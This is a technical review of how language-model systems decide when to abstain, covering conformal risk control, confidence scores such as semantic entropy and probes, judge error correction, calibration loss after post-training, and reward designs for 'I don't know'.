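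Conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, so it cannot simply use selective risk, which can increase. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the operator sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning that one more example hardly changes the chosen threshold, and that a loss that never increases is one way to get it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls the error rate among released answers, but only in the limit of a large holdout set.

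### What has to stay the same

The binomial bound assumes that holdout queries and future queries are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal risk control makes the slightly weaker assumption that the holdout queries and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Answers to the same question are not independent, so Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, used only one answer per mathematics problem in each trial, although two to four were available from each model.

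The model and the score must also stay fixed. A new system prompt, a different sampling temperature or an update from the model's supplier changes which answers are wrong or how they rank, and the operator then needs new holdout results. The holdout examples must not have been used to train the model. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the condition as a fixed model and examples that are exchangeable given its training data. The guarantee also fails to carry over when the queries change. Brom set a gate for 95% accuracy in English, and it met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales.

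Labels are a less obvious weak point, because the guarantee applies to whatever is labeled an error. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues inspected 100 of the puzzle answers by hand. A standard measure of word overlap with the reference answer misjudged 45, and a simpler measure, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, misjudged 13. They switched to a language model as judge and tuned it until it made four mistakes. By their calculation, the error rate measured with this judge is on average at most five percentage points below the true one. The true rate of wrong releases could therefore be about 13% rather than the measured 8.2%, which would exceed the 10% limit.

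### A poor score costs coverage

All of the guarantees hold regardless of the quality of the score, but a poor score can leave users with no answers. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of questions and its scores are random. Every threshold then has a selective risk of 40%, so a method with a 10% limit will find no acceptable threshold and withhold everything in at least 95% of holdout sets.

Dong and Shinnou (2026) show how much this depends on the model in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They sampled ten responses per question and scored each answer by how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives their CommonsenseQA results for a 5% limit with the exact binomial bound, over 100 random splits of the data.

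| Model | Error rate without a gate | Coverage | Splits with no passing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | none | 100 |

Their theorem requires a preset list of thresholds, with $\delta$ divided among them. The printed algorithm tests every observed score as a threshold at the full $\delta$ and continues after a failure, so neither the theorem nor the argument for ordered testing applies. Most of the measured error rates were still below their limits.

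Vicuna-13B is an exception. In the 14 splits where the method found a threshold, an average of 5.5% of the released test answers were wrong. Balaji explains that this can happen even with a valid method, because the permitted failure probability $\delta$ covers all holdout sets, including those that yield no threshold and so cannot break the limit. If a method returns a threshold with probability $P$, the guarantee implies only that a returned threshold is unsafe with probability at most $\delta/P$. If $\delta=0.10$ and the method returns a threshold for one holdout set in ten, every returned threshold could be unsafe.

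Balaji simulated this method with known risks. In one setting, with 78 holdout answers and a limit of half the model's error rate, it returned a threshold in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds were unsafe. The risk at the unsafe thresholds usually exceeded the limit by only 4% to 12% of the limit's value. With a better score, 154 answers and a less strict limit, the method returned a threshold in 56% of trials, and 0.3% of those thresholds were unsafe. An operator should therefore estimate how often the method would return a threshold before relying on one.

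Holdout sets are likely to be small when an expert has to label each answer. Balaji tested seven open-weight models on school mathematics with 67 to 158 holdout problems each. At a 5% error limit, with 20 thresholds and $\delta=0.10$, Bonferroni's correction requires at least 104 answers, all correct. Four of the seven holdout sets had fewer than 104 problems, and coverage was below 0.1% for every score. When the limit was set at three quarters of each model's error rate, average coverage was 5%. Testing the thresholds in order, starting at the smallest number of answers that could pass, raised it to 16%.

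A tighter bound would not have helped, since the exact binomial bound is already the tightest of its kind for a fixed threshold. The choice of score mattered more. At the same limit with Bonferroni's correction, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations gave about three times the coverage of a score based on the probabilities of the generated words.

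## Confidence scores for generated text

An image classifier computes a probability for each class on a fixed list, so its highest class probability is a natural confidence score. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats. The finished answer is one of an enormous number of possible strings, many of which mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. None of these strings has a probability equal to the model's confidence that the capital is Paris.

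The same problem arises with a question about the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869 after ten years of digging. Suppose a model divides 90% of its probability among four answers to that question.

| Answer | Tokens | Probability of the string | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1869" | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| "It opened in 1869" | 5 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" | 8 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
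| "1859" | 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The most probable string is "1859", the year the digging began. Yet the three correct wordings have a total probability of 0.60, twice that of the wrong answer. The wrong year comes first only because the model splits the probability of the right one among several wordings. Confidence in a meaning $m$ would be the sum over every string $y$ that expresses it:

$$P(m\mid x)=\sum_{y\,:\,\text{meaning}(y)=m} p(y\mid x).$$

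Nobody can list all those strings, so practical scores either estimate this sum or use a different measure. Even the exact sum would only measure how often the model produces a given year. If its training text often gave the year digging began as the year of the opening, the model could give 1859 a total of 0.95 and still be wrong.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the probability of the released string, which is the product of its token probabilities. The model computes these anyway, so the score costs almost nothing. But every factor is below 1, so long answers get low scores whether they are right or wrong. The usual correction takes the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens:

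$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \bar p=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

In the table, this correction moves the full sentence from last place to first, because most of its tokens repeat the question and are easy to predict. Easy tokens can also keep the average high when the model is unsure of an important one. If a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to each of seven routine tokens and 0.30 to the token that determines the year, the geometric mean is 0.85, and the answer passes a threshold of 0.80.

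Token probabilities are also less useful when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, note that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of the final "C" mostly reflects that sentence. Not all suppliers release token probabilities, and Michael and colleagues could not get usable ones for OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek.

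### Asking the model

Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True" in the reply. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this score, called P(True), in 2022. It requires one more short run of the model and measures confidence in the answer's content rather than its wording.

$$s(x,y)=p(\text{"True"}\mid x,\,y,\,\text{"Is this answer correct?"})$$

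An operator without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". This takes a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot.

All three versions tend to be too high when the answer is the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six instruction-tuned models (models trained further to act as assistants) the options of multiple-choice questions one at a time, either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. Confidence was 16 percentage points higher for the model's own reply with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration, and the change may help a gate less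 because lowering every score by a similar amount would leave the order of the scores almost unchanged.

Stated confidence is also coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence scores stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those stated by reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. Suppose the top 300 of 1,000 answers have a stated confidence of 95% and the next 250 have 90%. A gate can then release 30% or 55% of the answers but nothing in between, unless it picks randomly among tied answers.

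Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale, so that moving the threshold through much of its range barely changes coverage. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the facts they needed for a question and rate their confidence in each. The gate compared the average rating with a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced mean coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, but raising it again to 0.90 reduced coverage to 87.6%.

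### Running the model several times

Running the model repeatedly on the same question gives a direct estimate of the total probability of a meaning. Suppose ten runs on the Suez question give 1869 six times, 1859 three times and 1867 once, in various wordings. An answer's *agreement* score is the share of runs with the same meaning, so 1869 scores 0.6 and 1859 scores 0.3.

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely the meanings vary. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure in three steps:

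1. Sample $K$ answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a separate language model usually decides.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability of a group is its share of the answers, $p_k=|C_k|/K$, and

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. For the Suez question it is 0.90. Low entropy means high confidence, so the gate releases an answer when $H$ is below a limit.

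The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the system releases 1869 or 1859. The agreement score differs between the two answers. If the released answer comes from a separate run, as it often does, an operator who uses entropy alone can make much worse decisions about which answers to withhold.

Grouping also introduces errors. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that automatic methods matched a person's grouping on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs of answers. Running the model $K$ times takes more computation than grouping. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces that computation with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. A single run can also be enough. On mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that the lowest token probability in one answer did about as well as agreement or semantic entropy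 over five answers, though a model trained to assess itself did slightly better than all three.

Sampling the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 and sampled each question ten more times. In instruction-tuned models, 68% of these errors recurred with the same false name. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 0.51 on instruction-tuned models, barely better than chance.

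That last figure is probably too pessimistic as a general estimate. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had people check the answers and measured 0.76 for semantic entropy on an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also sampled with more randomness than Huang and colleagues, which makes identical repeats less likely.

Comparing several versions of a model can reveal uncertainty that is not apparent from one version. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, observe that a model may give an answer a high probability because the evidence supports it or because of chance in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned several versions on the same data and released an answer only if its lowest probability in any version exceeded the highest probability of every alternative. At equal coverage,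 this was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy. The operator needs access to the model's weights and has to train and run every version.

### Reading the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the numbers inside the network. In its simplest form it takes the activations $h(x,y)$ at one layer and computes

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x,y)+b)}},$$

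with weights $w$ and $b$ fitted on answers that someone has marked right or wrong. At run time it adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the activations and enough labelled answers. The classifier that outperformed token probabilities in Balaji's tests was of this kind.

The labels can also come from the model's own samples instead of from people. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single run, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains, so it needs repeated sampling only during training. The probe will share a weakness of semantic entropy, which is low when the model repeats the same error every time, so it learns to treat such errors as safe.

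It is unclear how much the activations reveal about the most confident errors. Huang and colleagues translated each layer's activations into next-token predictions and found that confident right and wrong answers settled in the same late layers, with no early sign that an answer was wrong. A trained probe might still find a difference, since it can use information that is not visible in the predicted token. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a usable internal signal of accuracy on mathematics problems, and adjusting the model's stated confidence to match it reduced the calibration error. A probe also depends on the kind of questions in its training data, so it may be less reliable when the inputs change.

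### No score is best everywhere

Ilia and Aziz compared seven scores on four small models and three sets of factual questions. People judged the answers. Stated confidence, P(True) and agreement each had the highest AUROC in three of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and token probabilities, with or without the length correction, had the highest in the other three. The highest AUROC in each combination ranged from 0.66 to 0.92. Agreement had the lowest AUROC in two combinations. Entropy over strings, without grouping by meaning, had the lowest in nine, as one would expect from the Suez example.

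Each combination had only 100 answers, so some of these rankings are due to chance. They still give operators good reason to test several scores on the model and task they will use, instead of adopting the one that did best in a paper.

### Who decides what is correct

Measuring selective risk requires judging whether each answer is correct. This is simple for image labels but harder for generated text, where a correct answer such as "after ten years of digging, in 1869" may share few words with the reference answer, "1869". Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 39% used a language model as judge, 28% measured word overlap with a reference answer, and only 9% used human labels, with some papers using several methods. Of the 61 papers that scored answers automatically, 14 had checked their method against human judgments.

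A judge can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Let $u$ be the share of right answers that it marks wrong and $v$ the share of wrong answers that it marks right. If the true selective risk is $R$, the measured one is on average

$$R_{\text{measured}}=(1-v)R+u(1-R).$$

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) express this relation in terms of accuracy. Their example is a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones.

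| True selective risk | Measured selective risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 34% |

This judge flattens the risk-coverage curve. Even a gate that never releases an error appears to have a risk of 10%, so an operator with a 5% limit would reject it. A lenient judge is more dangerous. If it accepts 30% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a gate with a true risk of 14% has a measured risk of 9.8% and passes a 10% limit. More labels from the same judge would increase the operator's confidence in this estimate without correcting it.

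If the two error rates are known, we can solve the equation for the true risk:

$$R=\frac{R_{\text{measured}}-u}{1-u-v}.$$

People have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts to estimate $u$ and $v$. By Lee and colleagues' formula, checking 100 right and 100 wrong answers still leaves an uncertainty of more than eight percentage points in each direction at a risk of 25%, even if the judge has marked an unlimited number of answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the checked sample is small. The sample should also come from answers that the gate would release, because the judge may miss fluent, confident errors more often than hesitant ones.

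Judge errors also affect comparisons between scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish errors that are independent of the confidence score from errors that are related to it. Independent errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5. If $h$ is the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that are correct and $w$ the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are correct, then

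$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-0.5=(h+w-1)(\text{AUROC}-0.5).$$

With both shares at 0.9, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. Better confidence scores lose more AUROC, but their ranking stays the same.

The ranking of confidence scores can change when their errors are correlated with those of the correctness measure. Word-overlap measures often favour short answers, as does string probability without a length correction, so the two can agree because of length alone. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length was itself a competitive confidence score when word overlap defined correctness, but ranked last when a language model judged correctness.

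Ilia and Aziz found that automatic judges can either lower or raise a confidence score's AUROC. Stated confidence on one Llama model had an AUROC of 0.92 by human judgement, but an average of 0.81 with their better automatic judges. For entropy over strings on a Qwen model, the AUROC rose from 0.67 by human judgement to an average of 0.96 with the worst judges. Independent errors could not cause such a rise, so either the errors must have been related to the score, or the judges accepted so few answers that the result was largely due to chance. Two judges with similar accuracy could also produce different rankings of the scores. Researchers therefore need to check on a sample that a judge leads to the same choice of score as human judgement, even if it usually agrees with people on individual answers.

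### Gating one claim at a time

Long answers often mix correct and incorrect claims. If a biography makes ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole text has only a 60% chance of being free of errors. A strict threshold on whole answers would withhold the biography, although nine or ten of its claims are probably true. A system can instead split the text into claims, score each one, and release only those that score above the threshold.

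*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims. The method generates 25 further answers to the same prompt, and a language-inference model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. The claim's score is the entropy of these three groups. If 20 answers support a claim, three are neutral and two contradict it, the entropy is 0.64. But if all 25 contradict it, the entropy is zero, the same as if all 25 supported it. The share of supporting answers avoids this mistake, since it is 0.8 in the first case and zero in the second.

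Claim-level gating measures coverage and risk per claim instead of per answer. If errors were independent, a selective risk of 5% per claim would still leave an error in about 40% of ten-claim answers. Claims from the same text are not independent, however, so a holdout set of 1,000 claims from 100 answers contains much less evidence than the binomial bound assumes. Removing a claim can also make the rest misleading, for example if the gate deletes "this drug is unsafe in pregnancy" and keeps the recommended dose.

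Şenol's method applies the idea before the model writes anything. It checks the average rating of the required facts, and the model then answers from the facts that passed. In a test of common misconceptions with a threshold of 0.90, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. Because 12% of the questions went unanswered, accuracy among answered questions rose only from 86.9% to 89.7%. By Şenol's count, only 31% of the abstentions were justified. The method also needs three prompts per question instead of one.

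### How well confidence matches accuracy

Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence in their preferred answers averaged 88%, but their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

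To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the actual age. Official life tables gave the true probability. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34%, while the true probability was 10%. For 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. The correlation between stated and true probabilities averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. A gate could therefore use the reasoning models' probabilities to rank answers on this task, but an operator should not put them directly into Chow's rule.

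The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. For newer ones, the best evidence comes from benchmarks that penalise wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake, so guessing never lowers a model's score. AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When it launched in November 2025, the leading models scored barely above zero. A later leaderboard had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and another in 2026 had GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, so scores from then on are not comparable with earlier ones.

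Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. The benchmark subtracts one point for each error, so the model's score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%. Its coverage was about 91% and its selective risk about 26%. The benchmark does not reward much more caution than this, because under Chow's rule a one-point penalty makes it best to answer whenever the probability of being right is above 0.5. An operator for whom errors do more harm would want a higher threshold.

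How often a model abstains can also change between versions. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so the additional answers were wrong at least as often as they were right.

### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example responses, then optimising it for responses that people prefer or that a program can verify. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards. Later work has confirmed the effect in open-weight models and partly explained it.

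Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effects of instruction tuning and the chat format separately. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but added 0.13 to the expected calibration error. The chat format added another 0.03. For the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models they tested, the two together raised the error from 0.06 to 0.42.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining encourages calibration because it rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually follows. If a base model were 70% confident in a meaning but right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability away from all the wordings of that meaning. Training should find such easy improvements, provided the model can predict which meaning it is likely to produce. Optimising for preferred answers does not create this incentive. In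 more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated by meaning, and many post-trained ones were overconfident. In one family of models, fine-tuning on examples, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, did little damage to calibration, while preference optimisation did a lot.

Written reasoning also made base models miscalibrated on mathematics, but underconfident rather than overconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the runs gave it. This fits the explanation, since a model has no access to the distribution of its answers before it has worked through the problem.

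Huang and colleagues measured what happens at the top of the scale, on 22,267 factual questions. With a threshold of 0.95 on the average token probability, their counts give these gates:

| Model | Coverage before | Selective risk before | Coverage after | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 4% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 3% | 31% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 3% | 25% | 11% |

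An operator who kept the base model's threshold after post-training would release far more errors. Part of the increase comes from higher coverage, and a stricter threshold might remove that part, so the table does not show how much the ranking deteriorated. The chat format also contributes to the increase. In a separate comparison of three models without that format, post-training still multiplied confident errors by 4 to 14, compared with 10 to 35 with it.

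The damage is at least partly reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning models on correct examples after reinforcement learning reduced calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, with an average AUROC of 0.879. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found that the internal direction that controls stated confidence in a base model still works in its instruction-tuned version.

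## Abstention learned by the model itself

An operator can instruct or train the model to write "I don't know" itself, so the system needs no separate score or threshold. But training roughly fixes how often the model abstains, whereas an operator with an external gate can move the threshold to change the share of answers released, for example from 40% to 60%.

### Telling the model what an error costs

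An operator can put Chow's rule into the prompt by announcing the kind of scoring that Song and colleagues used for hospital-database queries: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points, answering pays only when the probability $p$ of being right is above $t$, so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed adding a statement of this kind to the questions in standard benchmarks. (Their text gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

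Most benchmarks in effect set $t$ to zero, because they give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine worked this way and one gave partial credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore ranks above one that knows the same things but sometimes abstains. Developers choose models and training methods by these rankings, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, survive post-training. They expect adding hallucination benchmarks to help little, because the many accuracy scores would outweigh them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain.

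The same researchers tested the incentive in a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy: plain / safeguard | Penalty of 1, not announced: plain / safeguard | Penalty of 1, announced: plain / safeguard |
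|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that penalised errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Announcing the penalty also raised scores without the safeguard, by 0.03 to 0.20 points, but the models did not adjust enough. At announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard and would have done better by refusing every question.

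This experiment shows that accuracy scoring can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but it does not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to the reward models used in training, which may favour long and confident answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may still guess in ordinary conversation. Other researchers object that a penalty can go badly wrong when used as a training reward.

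### Payoffs and principles in the prompt

*I-CALM* tests how much prompting can change when a model abstains, without any training. The prompt includes a request for the model's confidence, payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when $p-(1-p)>0.4$, or $p>0.7$.

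A model that refuses more often will usually release fewer errors, so the researchers checked which answers it withheld. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that were or would have been wrong, and 19% of those that were or would have been right. The difference, 0.44, measures how well the model withheld wrong answers without also withholding right ones. It would be 1 for perfect abstention and 0 for abstention at random.

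Averaged over three models, this measure was 28.7% higher than for the best alternative at the same coverage. GPT-5 mini was the exception. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and cutting off at the same coverage gave 0.48, and 32% of the released answers were wrong instead of 36%. Both error rates are too high for the announced payoffs, because if GPT-5 mini had answered only when its true chance of being correct was above 0.7, at most about 30% of its released answers would have been wrong.

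The effect of merely permitting "I don't know" was much less predictable. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 0.2%. The reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the three components of *I-CALM*, and asking the models for their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

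Reinforcement learning can build the payoffs into the model. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each training question the model writes several responses, and a second language model grades them. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$\text{advantage}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation in the group}} .$$

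It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the model writes two responses to a question, one wrong and one "I don't know". Their rewards are −1 and 0, so their advantages are −1 and +1, and the model learns to abstain on such questions. If the first response had been right, the rewards would have been +1 and 0, and the abstention's advantage would have been −1. An abstention always earns 0, but training encourages it only where the model's attempts tend to fail. If abstentions earned −1 like errors, the wrong answer and the abstention would have equal rewards, and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

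In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from the CRAG benchmark using retrieved documents. Before training, it answered 92% of the questions, and 47% of those answers were wrong. After training, it answered 76%, and 26% of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy over all questions also rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so the training did more than teach it to abstain. A version trained without credit for abstention reached 60.3% accuracy over all questions, but it answered almost all of them, and 40% of its answers were wrong.

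Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining $r$, the model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being right is above $(1+r)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 84.6% | 31.8% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 76.0% | 25.5% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 23.8% |

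Here the reward worked as a rough control over coverage, though each setting required its own training run.

### When coverage will not move

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this control over coverage largely disappeared. They trained *TruthRL* models with the same three rewards for abstaining on nine combinations of model and question set, without retrieved documents. In eight of the nine, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the rewards. They also tested a wider range of rewards on one model. Coverage stayed near 100% at a reward of −1 but dropped abruptly at −0.9, even though a perfectly rational model would still attempt any question it had more than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Raising the reward from −0.9 to 0 changed coverage little and in no consistent direction.

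Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation, which is also the most direct reply to Kalai and colleagues. They agree that penalty scoring gives a rational agent the right threshold, but a model in training is not one. It changes by small steps, and the size of each step depends on how often it answers. Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a question, $v=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ the corresponding internal quantity, and $m$ the average score for answering. Training also includes an anchor, a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model's value $v_0$. In the simplest case, $v$ changes at the rate

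$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The factor in front is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when $P$ is 0.001. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no push from the reward to start again, or from the anchor to return to its old behaviour.

If every question had its own $v$, training would lower it for hard questions and raise it for easy ones. But a network uses the same parameters for all questions, so when answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions can also lower the probability of answering the easy ones. Che and colleagues produced this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 500 questions it could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal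 from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of the reward when a group of $G$ responses contains one answer and $G-1$ abstentions. The answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong. In such groups, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and training pushes the model to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

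Zhang and colleagues cite this work to explain their narrow ranges of coverage, but Che and colleagues predict a drift towards refusing everything, whereas the *TruthRL* models settled at coverages between 19% and 92%. On PopQA, about 80% of one model's original answers were wrong, so answering everything would have lost points, yet the trained versions still answered about a fifth of the questions. The mechanism may help to explain why coverage is hard to change, but not the level at which it settles. Che and colleagues also restricted the model's first token to answering or refusing, and did not test refusals in free text.

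Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and to apply a threshold only when the model is used. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already trained models in a similar way, combining a reward for correctness with a Brier penalty, the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. The reward for correctness is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the lowest average penalty it could achieve is 0.21, by reporting 0.3.

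### Answering better or abstaining better

*TruthRL* changes both a model's answers and its abstentions, and the usual scores don't separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions incorrectly and the second 8%, but the second also answers 72% of all questions correctly, against 5% for the first. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also be 99% accurate on its safest 5%. A fair comparison requires equal coverage. A trained model has only one coverage, so the researchers set the threshold of an external gate to release the same number of answers as the trained model.

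They then split the selective risk at coverage $c$ exactly:

$$R(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}} .$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of errors training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the *rejection precision*, the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.70 withholds four answers, three of them wrong, so the rejection precision is 75%. The gate changes no answers, so $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero and the risk is $\frac{0.4}{0.6}-0-\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times0.75$, or 17%. If training also corrected answer 3, $G_{\text{ans}}$ would be 1/6 and the same abstentions would give a risk of zero.

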